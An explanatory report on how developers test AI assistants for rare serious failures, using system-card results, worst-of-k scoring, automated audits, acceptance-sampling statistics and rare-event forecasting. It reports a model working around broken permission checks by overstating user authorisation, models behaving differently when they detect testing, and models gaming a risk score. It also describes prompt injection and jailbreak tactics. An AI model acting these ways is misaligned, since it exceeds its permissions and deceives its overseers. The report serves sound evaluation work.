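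An assistant's behaviour can drift over a long conversation. For example, a user might mention chest pain in his first message, be told to call an ambulance, and spend the next 40 messages arguing that he has only pulled a muscle. By then the assistant may be suggesting stretches instead. Testers can ask the same question at the start, middle and end of a conversation and compare the answers. They can also record when the assistant first raises a concern. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 tended to question the purpose of a potentially harmful request earlier in the conversation than previous models had.

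Models can fail in less-tested languages in ways they don't in English. For example, an assistant might tell a mother who asks in Somali about her newborn's fever how to keep the baby cool, when it would have told an English speaker to go to hospital. Anthropic notes in its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that output quality varies by language. General knowledge tests in other languages won't show whether the model still gives urgent warnings. To check this, the developer needs a fluent speaker, preferably a clinician, to compare answers to the same question across languages. The speaker also needs to write some prompts from scratch, because translated English questions may not resemble what a Somali mother would write.

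An assistant that relies on tools can also fail when the tools fail. For example, if a search of a drug-interaction database times out, the assistant might tell the user that it found no interaction between two drugs, which is true but dangerously misleading. Testers can make the tool fail, return an empty page or supply ten-year-old advice, then check whether the assistant tells the user what it couldn't verify. When Anthropic monitored internal use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. These and a few related behaviours occurred in fewer than 0.01% of the model's monitored outputs.

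Finally, some people will try to misuse the model. They may disguise a request as fiction, claim a profession they don't have, spread a task over many innocent-looking messages or keep asking. Others use *prompt injection*, hiding instructions in a web page or email that the model reads while working for someone else. For example, a seller of fake cures could hide an instruction telling the health assistant to recommend their product. The user may never see the instruction.

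### What the 2026 system cards report

OpenAI and Anthropic both test for most of these problems. The next table compares GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5.5 with Claude Opus 5, based on the Astra card and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5.

| Kind of test | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | As good or better in every category of hard prompts from real use | Slightly worse on single messages, mainly about illegal substances |
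| Harmless requests | Fewer needless refusals and judgmental caveats | Rarely refused |
| Conversations of several messages | Significantly better on self-harm and violence | Better on biological weapons, worse on surveillance and influence operations, similar on mental health |
| Actions with tools | Better at avoiding harmful actions | Helped most with legitimate security work, but refused malicious requests least, among the models compared |
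| Prompt injection | Resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% | Similar or better on every test reported |

The two columns can't be compared because each company wrote its own prompts and rules. Even within one company's results, different rows support different conclusions. Opus 5.5's results on security work show the familiar trade-off between caution and helpfulness, which a combined score could have hidden.

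A model's results can also differ between single messages and conversations. Opus 5.5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 on single harmful requests but better in conversations about biological weapons. In OpenAI's conversations about self-harm and violence, typically no single message reveals that the user may mean harm, so testing the model on one message at a time would miss the problem.

Mental health results have sometimes changed a lot between models. *Section 8*, a set of third-party notes on Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos Preview, lists an appropriate response rate of 94% in conversations about suicide and self-harm, compared with 64% for Claude Opus 4.6. The notes attribute the improvement to updated graders, which checked, among other things, whether the model referred people to crisis services. Part of the 30-point gain may therefore come from the change in graders. Before treating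 such a gain as progress, a developer should score the old model's answers with the new graders too.

Results also depend on which protections are switched on. OpenAI ran its main tests of harmful requests without its products' filters, to see how the model behaved on its own, but kept the teen protections on when it tested for under-18s. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on the company's website, where the model receives extra safety instructions before each conversation. Both kinds of test are useful, but the acceptance criterion should apply to the assistant with its protections on, because that is the version the volunteers in the feedback programme will use. If the assistant passes only because of a filter, the developer should record that in case someone later offers the model without the filter.

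Both of Anthropic's September cards report slightly worse handling of single harmful requests than in earlier Claude models. Each decline may be acceptable on its own, but such declines can add up if each model has to match only the one before.

OpenAI introduced its hard prompts because models scored so high on the older tests that the scores no longer distinguished one model from another. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, argued that when a model aces every test for some property, a developer should either presume that the model has the property or admit that it needed better tests. An easy test is still useful for a release decision because failing it would be alarming, but passing it adds little evidence that the model is safe.

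### Asking the same question many times

A single pass through a list of edge cases can miss failures, because a model's answers vary. If the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one prompt 5% of the time, a single try will probably look fine. The chance of at least one failure in $k$ independent tries is

$$1-(1-p)^k$$

where $p$ is the chance of failure on each try. With $p$ at 5% and 16 tries, it is 56%.

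*Worst-of-k scoring* measures this. Testers collect $k$ answers to each prompt, keep only the lowest score, and average those scores over all the prompts. HealthBench, a test OpenAI published in 2025, applies the method to medical advice. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 doctors helped write the criteria for judging answers, such as whether the model tells the user to seek emergency care. Each criterion adds or subtracts points, and a grader model decides which ones an answer meets. If four answers to one conversation score 70, 65, 72 and 10, the worst-of-four score is 10, while the average is about 54, which hides the bad answer that a user could have received.

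However, an answer can lose HealthBench points for missing a heart attack or for leaving out a useful detail, and the total doesn't show which, so the score is not a failure rate. The developer in the example would need to pick out the criteria where a failure could seriously harm someone and count those failures separately. Anthropic ran HealthBench and a related test, HealthBench Professional, on its September models and reported the results under capabilities, separately from its safety tests on suicide and eating disorders. The scores also depend on correct settings. OpenAI revised Astra's HealthBench results 19 days after publishing the model's card because it had misconfigured the tests.

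OpenAI applied the same principle to jailbreaks as a pass-or-fail test. An attacking model could read Astra's replies and change its approach over several messages, and Astra passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any of $n$ attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) reports results from a benchmark by the security company Gray Swan that used 1,130 attacks in 28 scenarios. Attackers had a 0.2% chance of success against Claude Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Against GPT-5.6 Sol, they had a 20.0% chance with 15 attempts.

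If every attempt on Opus 5 had the same independent 0.2% chance of success, at least one of 15 attempts would have succeeded about 3% of the time. The actual figure was lower, which suggests that the failures were concentrated in certain attacks or scenarios. Concentrated failures give a developer specific weaknesses to work on, so it should record the failure rate for each prompt as well as the overall score.

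Worst-of-k scoring also magnifies the graders' mistakes. If a grader wrongly flags 1% of good answers, and the assistant answers a prompt well 16 times, there is a 15% chance that at least one answer gets flagged. Someone has to read the flagged answer before the developer concludes that the model failed.

The choice of $k$ is partly arbitrary. If 5,000 parents a month ask about a newborn's fever, they will receive 5,000 answers, and some parents will get the worst of them, so a $k$ of 16 is less harsh than it may sound.

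### Letting one model probe another

People can write a few hundred good edge cases, but not thousands of long conversations. In *automated auditing*, a developer uses one model to test the candidate model. The developer gives the auditing model a short brief, such as "a carer who is exhausted and wants permission to skip her father's tablets". The auditor plays the carer and bases each message on the candidate's replies. If the candidate uses tools, the auditor can also invent the tools' output. Another model then scores the finished conversation against a list of bad behaviours, and people read the conversations it flags.

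Anthropic calls its automated audit its most comprehensive test of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the audit covers thousands of simulated scenarios, and Opus 5.5 achieved the best scores of any model so far. Anthropic had also broadened its alignment testing to include longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents. Three weeks earlier, Mythos 5.1 had done slightly worse than Opus 5 on overall misaligned behaviour in the audit, cooperating with misuse and accepting unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily.

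Opus 5.5 got a record score in the audit but had a low rate of refusing malicious requests in the security tests. These results can both be true because the audit covers many other behaviours, such as taking actions that are hard to reverse. But someone who read only the launch announcement would get a more favourable impression than someone who read the whole card.

One known weakness of this method is that a simulated person may not react as a real one would. In a separate test of whether a version of Mythos 5.1 with its safeguards removed could run an influence campaign, Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. A simulated carer may likewise give up after one firm answer, when a real one would try again in the middle of the night.

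The auditor, the scorer and the candidate may also share blind spots, especially if they come from one company. Mowshowitz complained that most of the Opus 4.6 card consisted of Claude models evaluating Claude. If all three models have learned the same outdated advice about fevers, the audit will miss the error. Automated audits can miss rare behaviour too. Something that happens once in 10,000 conversations would turn up 0.3 times on average in 3,000 ordinary ones, although an auditor that steers conversations towards likely problems may find it more often. The candidate may also detect that it is being tested and change its behaviour.

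A developer can measure some of these errors by running the audit on an earlier version of the assistant with a fault that doctors have confirmed, and counting how often the audit finds it. If the audit finds the fault in only half the runs, a clean result for the new candidate is much weaker evidence that it has no such fault. OpenAI added a similar caution to the Astra card six days after publishing it, writing that observing no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable across settings.

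### Covering combinations

Some failures appear only when several circumstances come together. Suppose the developer picks five things to vary in its health tests:

- the user, who may be a parent, a patient, a carer, a nurse or a teenager (5 values);
- the language, chosen from four (4 values);
- the length of the conversation before the key question (3 values);
- the state of the search tool, which may work, fail or return an outdated page (3 values);
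- the user's mood, which may be calm, worried or desperate (3 values).

That makes 5 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 540 combinations. An automated auditor can test them all, but this is expensive if doctors have to read the answers. Software testers often settle for *pairwise coverage*, in which every pair of values appears together in at least one test. There are 5 × 4 = 20 pairings of user and language, and each test can include only one of them, so pairwise coverage needs at least 20 cases. Choosing the other values carefully lets the same cases cover most or all of the remaining pairs.

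Testing pairs requires far fewer tests, and it works when one or two circumstances cause the failure. If the assistant mishandles any question from a desperate teenager, one of the tests will include that pair. But if it fails only when the desperate teenager writes in Somali, the tests may miss it. There are 5 × 4 × 3 = 60 combinations of user, language and mood, so 20 tests leave at least 40 untested. Covering every combination of three values would take at least 60 tests. The developer might do that for the most dangerous situations and use pairs for the rest.

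Testers may miss a failure even in a combination on the list if they try that combination once and the assistant fails only one time in ten. Pairwise coverage also can't reveal a failure that depends on something nobody chose to vary, such as whether the user attached a photograph.

### When to stop exploring

Testers doing open-ended probing can always try another question, but the results give some indication of how much remains to be found. Testers should carry on while new types of failure keep turning up. Once they keep finding the same few, more probing of the same kind is less likely to reveal new ones.

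The *Good–Turing estimate*, a formula from statistics, puts a number on this:

$$P(\text{next probe finds a new type}) \approx \frac{\text{types seen exactly once}}{\text{number of probes}}$$

If testers make 500 probes of the health assistant and six of the failure types they find turn up only once, the estimated chance that the next probe will find a new type is 6/500, or 1.2%. This works because any of the 500 probes could have come last. The last probe would have found a new type only if no other probe had found the same one, and that is true of six of the 500. Another 100 probes would therefore find about one new type.

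The calculation assumes that the probes are independent draws from a single process, which is rarely true of red-teaming, the deliberate search for ways to make a model fail. A tester who finds a weakness tries ten variations on it. A type seen once then becomes a type seen several times, so the estimate falls even though nobody has searched for other types of failure. The estimate can rise sharply again when a tester with different experience joins. If five of the six types came from 100 probes by paediatric nurses and only one from 400 probes by an automated auditor, it makes sense to ask the nurses for more probes.

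The count also depends on how testers sort failures, since "wrong dose for a child" and "wrong dose for an adult" could be one type or two. With only six types seen once, the true chance could easily be half or double the estimate. The figure is therefore more useful for deciding where to spend the next week of testing than for proving that testing is complete. The estimate also ignores severity. A 1.2% chance of finding a new type of failure is a good reason to stop if that failure would be another clumsy phrase, but not if it would be another way to miss meningitis.

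### Hard cases and ordinary use

Suppose the developer ends up with 200 hard health prompts, and the candidate model gives a dangerous answer to 12 of them. That 6% rate is 60 times the limit of 1 in 1,000, but the model may still meet the limit in ordinary use, where most questions are easier. OpenAI likewise says that error rates on its hard prompts from real conversations do not represent average use.

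The way testers choose prompts also affects comparisons between models. OpenAI used attacker models, instructed to defeat its earlier models, to produce its fixed set of jailbreaks, so it expected the earlier models to do badly on that set. A new model that was no safer overall, but failed on different prompts, would look better. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker it had not used in training. This tests whether Astra had merely learned to resist familiar attacks, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage. To compare the health assistant fairly with its predecessor, the developer would need some prompts that testers chose without looking at either model's answers.

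The developer would need to know what share of health conversations are as hard as the test to turn the 6% into a rate for users. Suppose 1 in 500 is that hard, and the assistant fails in 0.2 of every 1,000 of the others. The overall rate is then about 0.3 in 1,000, well below the limit. If 1 in 50 is that hard, the same test results give an overall rate of about 1.4 in 1,000, which is over the limit.

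## How much testing shows that failures are rare?

The developer's acceptance criterion requires the upper confidence bound on the rate of serious failures to be below 1 in 1,000 high-stakes health conversations. Suppose the candidate model handles 500 test conversations and the doctors who read them find no serious failures. A model with a serious failure rate of exactly 1 in 1,000 would also have no failures in a test of this size about 61% of the time, so the developer has learned little about whether the candidate meets the criterion. The developer needs a longer test and has to decide beforehand what to do if a failure occurs.

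### What a clean test supports

If a model has a probability $p$ of failing in any one conversation, it gets through $n$ independent conversations without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper confidence bound $U$ is the failure rate at which a clean test would be only just plausible. At 95% confidence, that means a 5% chance:

$$(1-U)^n = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

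For $U$ to be below 0.001, $n$ must exceed $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$, or about 2,994.2, so the developer needs 2,995 conversations without a serious failure. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) gets the same number for a different problem, false alarms from a tool that checks documents for AI-written text.

The *rule of three* approximates the bound as $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and $\ln(1-U)$ is close to $-U$ for small rates. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean tests and about 0.1% after 3,000.

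The feedback programme's 2,000 high-stakes health conversations are therefore too few. Even if all of them are clean, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 1.5 in 1,000, and a model with that rate would give 300 dangerous answers in a month of full release. At the same pace of use, the programme would have to run for six weeks instead of four to collect enough conversations. The safety margin set earlier raises the requirement to 4,680 clean conversations, because the bound then has to be below 0.64 in 1,000.

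Looser limits need far less testing. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (Zhao, 2026) gives a sample criterion for a customer-support assistant that requires the upper bound on the rate of serious failures in billing disputes to be below 2.5%. A developer could meet it with 119 conversations with no serious failures. A limit of 1 in 20,000 would take about 60,000 such conversations, and a limit of 1 in a million would take about 3 million.

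Doctors have dealt with the same problem for decades, for example when a new treatment has not yet harmed anyone. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) credits Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983) with the classic warning that seeing no events doesn't show that the risk is zero. The textbook margin of error fails when there are no failures, because it is calculated from the observed rate and so gives zero plus or minus zero.

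If the test does produce failures, the developer can use the *Clopper–Pearson bound*, which extends the same reasoning. With $k$ failures in $n$ tests, the bound is the rate $U$ at which $k$ or fewer failures would have a 5% chance:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} U^i (1-U)^{n-i} = 0.05$$

In the programme's 2,000 conversations, one failure raises the upper bound from 0.15% to 0.24%, two raise it to 0.31% and three to 0.39%. A lower bound can also be calculated, but it is uninformative when a test finds no failures. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) applied the method to harmful outputs and got a lower bound of zero whenever the sample contained none. A test with no failures is therefore compatible with a model that never fails or one that fails almost as often as the upper bound allows.

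"95% confidence" means that a model exactly at the limit would pass this test at most 5% of the time, not that a model that passes has a 95% chance of being within the limit. How far to trust a pass also depends on how many of the models tested are bad. If 90 of 100 candidates are exactly at the limit and the other 10 fail only 0.2 times in 1,000, then on average 4.5 of the 90 and 5.5 of the 10 will pass the test of 2,995 conversations, so nearly half the models that pass should not have. A developer with good reasons to expect a safe candidate, such as a safe predecessor and good results on edge cases, can put more trust in the same result.

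### Allowing a few failures

A developer that allows no failures will often reject good models. A candidate that fails in 0.02% of health conversations, a fifth of the limit, has only a 55% chance of completing 2,995 of them without a failure.

Factories that can't inspect every item use *acceptance sampling*. An inspector draws $n$ items at random from a batch and rejects the batch if more than $c$ of them are defective. According to *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?*, a page in the handbook of NIST, the American standards institute, plans of this kind are the most common and the easiest to use. For the health assistant, the items are test conversations and the batch is everything users will ask after release. Under each plan in the table, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing.

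| Failures allowed ($c$) | Tests needed ($n$) | Chance of passing if the true rate is 0.02% | If it is 0.05% | If it is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,995 | 55% | 22% | 5% |
| 1 | about 4,740 | 75% | 31% | 5% |
| 2 | about 6,290 | 87% | 39% | 5% |
| 4 | about 9,150 | 96% | 52% | 5% |

The developer can mistakenly release a bad model or reject a good one. Quality engineers call the chance of the first mistake the consumer's risk and the chance of the second the producer's risk. NIST gives typical values of 1% to 20% for each. In the table, the consumer's risk stays at 5%, while the producer's risk for the 0.02% model falls from 45% to 4% as the test gets longer. The names are a little misleading for an AI assistant, because users also lose if the developer rejects a good candidate and keeps a more dangerous model in service.

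A test that allows one failure can be as strict as one that allows none, because it requires more runs. Changing plans partway through, however, makes the test less strict. Suppose a developer plans to run 2,995 tests with no failures allowed, sees one, and decides to accept it. A model at the limit would pass under that revised rule 20% of the time. Running more tests only partly fixes this. If the developer continues to 4,740 tests and passes the model as long as there are no further failures, the chance that such a model passes is still about 8%, because it has had two chances to pass.

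NIST describes plans that allow for this properly. In double sampling, the inspector can accept, reject or draw a second sample, and the plan sets the rules for both samples in advance. Sequential plans let the inspector decide after any item if the evidence is strong enough. They need fewer tests on average, but nobody knows beforehand how long the inspection will take.

The bottom row also shows why a developer wants a model's failure rate to be well below the limit. A candidate with a 0.05% failure rate fails half as often as the limit allows, yet even with 9,150 tests it passes only about half the time. If a doctor needs five minutes to judge each answer, that test takes about 760 hours of reading, compared with 250 for the shortest one. Graders' mistakes and ways of reading fewer answers also matter, but the larger danger is testing the wrong 9,150 conversations.

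### Tests that resemble one another

These figures assume that the tests are independent. Suppose testers write 300 health questions and produce ten versions of each, making 3,000 tests. If the assistant always passes or fails all ten versions of a question together, the 3,000 tests provide only as much evidence as 300. The upper bound after no failures is then 1%, ten times the limit.

Reality usually lies in between, and survey statisticians have a rough correction for it:

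$$n_{\text{effective}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

Here $m$ is the number of tests in each group and $\rho$ measures how alike the results within a group are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). With ten versions of each question and $\rho$ at 0.5, the 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 545 independent ones, and the bound is about 0.55%. If the model passes every test, the developer can't estimate $\rho$ from the results, because there are no failures to compare. The developer has to use results from earlier models or assume a cautiously high value.

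Zhao warns that 2,000 observations can contain far less information than 2,000 independent trials if their results are correlated. The causes of correlation Zhao lists include shared users, shared search results and the earlier turns of a conversation, and the feedback programme has all of these. For example, a mother with a sick baby may come back five times in a night. If 400 volunteers account for all 2,000 high-stakes conversations, in the worst case the developer has 400 independent tests and a bound of about 0.75% on the failure rate.

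Rewording questions is still useful. Zhao cites work by Sclar and colleagues in which the accuracy of one model, LLaMA-2-13B, differed by up to 76 percentage points between prompt formats that meant the same thing. But the developer usually learns more about the overall failure rate from 3,000 different questions than from 300 questions asked ten ways.

### A sample unlike real use

The developer can't sample real conversations at random the way a factory inspector samples a batch, because the conversations it wants to know about haven't happened yet. Suppose the testers use only text, but users attach a photograph in 1 of every 50 real health conversations, and the assistant dangerously misreads 10% of the photographs. Those failures alone would occur in 2 of every 1,000 health conversations, twice the limit, yet the developer could run a million text conversations without seeing one.

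Like a score on edge cases, the number of faults that testers find or fix is a poor guide to the failure rate. Zhao's classic example is a study by Adams of nine large IBM software products, in which about a third of the observed faults would each cause a failure roughly once in 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent 0.02 failures a year. Fixing a single fault that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many.

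The mix of questions can matter as much as the model. In results that Zhao cites, GPT-4o scored 90.9% on one reading-comprehension test and 55.2% on another. If nine in ten of a user's questions resemble the first test and the rest resemble the second, the user should expect about 87% correct answers. With the opposite mix, the user should expect about 59%. The developer can get closer to the real mix by replaying past conversations. It can also test dangerous situations more often than they occur and then weight the results by their true frequency, but only if it knows that frequency.

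A test result also applies only to the version the developer tested, including its instructions, filters and search tools. If somebody changes the filter after 1,500 clean conversations, the developer can't just run another 1,495 and combine the two sets. The developer has to start again or show that the change couldn't affect the answers.

### Many categories and many attempts

The developer may want a separate claim about each of 20 kinds of health question, from fevers to heart medicines. If it spreads 2,995 clean tests evenly among them, each kind gets about 150 and the bound for each is about 2%. The overall claim holds for the tested mix, but it doesn't extend to fevers alone.

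Suppose it instead runs 2,995 tests for each kind of question, nearly 60,000 across all 20 kinds, and releases the assistant only if there are no failures. A model at the limit on even one kind still has at most a 5% chance of release. But a good model, with a failure rate of 0.02% on every kind, has less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of release.

A developer who opens only the topics that pass risks the opposite error. If 20 topics all have failure rates exactly at the limit, there is a 64% chance that at least one will pass by luck. The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the tests. Each of the 20 topics then gets 0.25%, which doubles the number of clean conversations needed per topic to 5,989. *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a test of this type,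 in which 20 possible cut-offs for accepting a model's answers each get a twentieth of the permitted error. The correction works even if the test results are related.

The number of test cases needed rises slowly with the number of candidate rules. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, tests 315 candidate rules against an error limit of 5%. Certifying one of them takes at least 171 cases without an error, compared with 59 for a single rule chosen beforehand.

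Repeated attempts cause the same trouble over time. Say the first version of the assistant fails its test. The developer makes a change, draws 2,995 new conversations and tries again. If the changes do nothing and every version is exactly at the limit, each has a 5% chance of passing. After ten versions, the chance that at least one has passed is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 40\%$$

This can happen without anyone cheating. The team fixes the failures it finds and may sincerely believe that the tenth version finally works. Banning retesting would be foolish, because fixes often help and a good model can fail by bad luck.

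The developer can allow for repeated attempts in advance. If it expects to test ten versions, it can allow each one a 0.5% chance of error, which requires 5,296 conversations without a failure per attempt. If it can't predict the number of versions, it can assign half of the total 5% to the first, half of the remainder to the second, and so on. The first attempt then requires 3,688 conversations without a failure and the second 4,380. The test will be much longer by the tenth attempt, because each new version is another chance to pass by luck.

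Using the same conversations each time is worse, because the developer ends up training the assistant on the test. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) avoids this by using separate data to generate candidate prompts, to certify and choose among them, and to run the final evaluation. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) works out confidence bounds for AI agents that keep testing new versions of themselves on one benchmark. For a developer with plenty of health conversations, it is easier to reserve a fresh, unseen set for each attempt. The developer should also record every attempt, because someone who sees only the clean result from version ten can't know about the nine earlier versions.

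### Forecasting failures too rare to see

Some failures are almost impossible to observe in testing but, as *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) points out, will still occur after release. Counting is hopeless for these failures, so the developer has to learn more from each test than whether one answer was safe.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones, Tong and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, proposed measuring how close each query comes to causing a failure. They call the chance that a query produces the bad behaviour its *elicitation probability*. An ordinary test gives the same result for two queries that both received safe answers, even if one leads to a dangerous answer once in 100 tries and the other once in a billion.

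A few questions can account for most of the danger. If 999 questions each have a one-in-a-billion chance of getting a dangerous answer and one has a 1-in-100 chance, almost all the expected failures come from that one. As more people use the model, some will ask questions more likely to get a dangerous answer than any in the test, so the highest elicitation probability rises. The forecast estimates how fast.

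The method has four steps:

1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of each test query, for instance by asking it many times and counting the bad answers.
2. Convert each probability into a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, using natural logarithms. A one-in-a-billion chance scores about −3.0, a chance of 1 in 1,000 about −1.9, and an even chance about 0.4.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher. Fit a straight line, $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is that share.
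4. Extend the line. The score that one query in $n$ exceeds is $-(\log n + b)/a$, and reversing the formula in step 2 turns it back into a probability.

Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with extremes such as record floods, gives a reason to expect a straight line. Under fairly general conditions, the maximum of many random values tends towards one of three families of distribution. For one of them, the Gumbel family, the logarithm of the share above a score falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues use an analogy with the regular way models improve with more training to argue that language models belong to this family. They don't prove this, but they check whether the assumption works.

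In an example with invented figures, the health assistant's developer has tested 1,000 questions, and the fitted line rises by 0.4 for every tenfold increase in the number of questions.

| The worst question among | Score | Chance of a dangerous answer to it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tested) | −2.6 | about 1 in 700,000 |
| 1,000 (tested) | −2.2 | about 1 in 8,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.8 | about 1 in 400 |
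| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.4 | about 1 in 60 |

The developer would probably have seen no dangerous answers in 1,000 ordinary conversations. But the forecast gives it reason to expect that somebody will soon ask a question the assistant gets wrong once in every 60 tries.

### How good were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues tested the method mainly on misuse. They chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics and had another model write 100,000 queries on each. They split the queries into test sets of 100 to 1,000 and "deployment" sets of 10,000 to 90,000, so they could compare each forecast with what happened in the deployment set. The models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. As a baseline, they fitted a bell curve to all the scores (the *log-normal* method) instead of fitting a line to the top ten.

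For the worst query in deployment, the forecasts were off by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), compared with about 250 (2.4 orders) for the baseline. 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten, so a minority must have missed by far more. Larger test sets improved the forecasts. The line-fitting method underestimated the danger 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the baseline. An unbiased method would underestimate it half the time, so line-fitting tends to overestimate the danger, which is the safer error.

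Two other forecasts worked better. The first was for the share of queries with an elicitation probability above some threshold, such as 50%, when the test set contained no or almost no such queries. The line was off by about 0.8 orders of magnitude and the baseline by 3 to 4. The second was for the chance of at least one bad output across all the deployment queries. The line was off by 1.3 orders of magnitude and the baseline by 2.5. That chance could be high even when no single query was very dangerous, because many small probabilities add up.

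The method also worked on questions that weren't attempts at misuse. Jones and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet up to 100,000 sets of instructions, for roles such as sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions in which one option was bad, such as gaining power or avoiding a shutdown. The method's forecast of the highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by an average of 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the baseline. But a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may have little to do with how it behaves at work.

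An average error of a factor of 50 is much too large for an acceptance criterion of 1 in 1,000. A developer could still use the forecast as a warning, and its doctors could start by reading the ten highest-scoring questions.

### What later work found

In their main experiments, Jones and colleagues mostly calculated the probability that the model would produce one particular sentence, because estimating a probability of 1 in 10,000 by repeated sampling takes tens of thousands of answers to a single question. A harmful answer can take many forms, and this calculation covers only one. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, they used repeated sampling, and the forecasts of the worst query were off by only 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. That experiment left out topics where the model had already failed often in the test.

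In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability that a model misbehaves by sampling from an altered version that misbehaves more often, then correcting for the alteration. This took a tenth to a twentieth as many samples as repeatedly sampling the original model, and about 500 were enough to estimate a probability near 1 in 10,000. The method requires access to the model's weights, which outside testers usually don't have.

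Their results also show that checking one answer per request can miss most failures. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. When Llama 3.1 8B answered each request once, picking the likeliest word at every step, it gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with the usual randomness, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Qwen2.5 7B also started at 1.6% but reached 64%, so the one-answer test missed a difference in safety between the two models. Rewording requests also had a large effect. For one request, an innocent paraphrase raised the chance of a harmful answer from another model, Phi-4, from less than one in a million to 19%.

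Angell and colleagues then used their estimates to forecast the worst case among rewordings they had held back, and the forecasts fitted well. But this was an easy test, because they split the rewordings at random, so the held-back ones were mostly new versions of requests already in the test set, and because the held-back set was only about twice as large as the test set.

Another approach estimates the rate of rare failures in stages. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) first find a moderately bad group of prompts, such as the worst tenth, then search among similar prompts for a worse group, and multiply the shares. Three steps of one tenth each, followed by a group in which 40% of prompts cause the failure, give an overall rate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.4, or 4 in 10,000. They needed as few as 200 evaluations and no access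 to the model's weights. However, the prompts are artificially generated, and Eshra and colleagues say that their probabilities shouldn't be read as estimates of failure rates in deployment. They also measured only overlong and repetitive answers, which waste money but don't injure anyone.

The assumption most likely to fail is that test queries come from the same distribution as real ones. Jones and colleagues varied the number of queries but not the kind. They suggest drawing realistic queries from past conversations or a small beta test, but note that attackers adapt and people find new uses for a model.

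Even a fair sample can be too small to include rare but dangerous questions. In the ranking of edge cases, care-home managers asking how to reorganise residents' medicines made up 50 of 200,000 health conversations a month, so the programme's sample of 2,000 has a 61% chance of containing none. If it contains none, and those questions are far more dangerous than the rest, a line through the ten worst scores from ordinary parents and patients won't reflect that danger.

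*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) works out how much each of three sources contributes to the forecast's error. The first is noise from having only a few high scores, which with ten points usually makes the forecast too high. This may be one reason Jones and colleagues overestimated more often than they underestimated. The second is a bend in the true line, which can make the forecast too high or too low. The third is the absence of rare kinds of input from the test, which always makes the forecast too low.

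They then tried the method on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen for its large error, the forecast from 250 test prompts for 2,050 others was about 60 times too low. This is the best evidence so far against relying on the reassuring 34% from the original experiments, where one model wrote every query on a topic from the same instructions, making the queries more uniform than those of real people. However, the test covered only one narrow behaviour, and all the prompts came from one dataset.

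Schwarzer and Niekum propose changing the model to make its failures easier to forecast, instead of changing the forecasting method. During training, they repeatedly split a set of tasks into a small test group and a large deployment group, and adjust the model so that the line through the test group's results predicts the worst results in the deployment group. In a game where a model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the squared error of the forecast by a factor of about 60 and made the worst leaks much less likely. On the toxic prompts, a gentler version of the training reduced the squared error by a factor of 3.2 and improved the forecast in 33 of 40 held-out sets.

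The largest model they trained had 8 billion parameters, far smaller than a leading assistant. They also acknowledge that a model trained to do well on a risk score may lower the score without becoming safer. Their score was based only on the first word of a reply, so a model could have learned to reveal the password later in the sentence. To check, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from the trained model, and none revealed the password.

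## Can real conversations predict how the model will behave?

A developer with an assistant already in use has plenty of realistic test material. If the health assistant's predecessor also has 10 million conversations a month, it has 2,995 high-stakes health conversations in less than half a day. The developer can delete the old assistant's answers, have the candidate write new ones, and count the serious failures before any volunteer is at risk. This method is called deployment simulation, and Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published a large test of it in June 2026.

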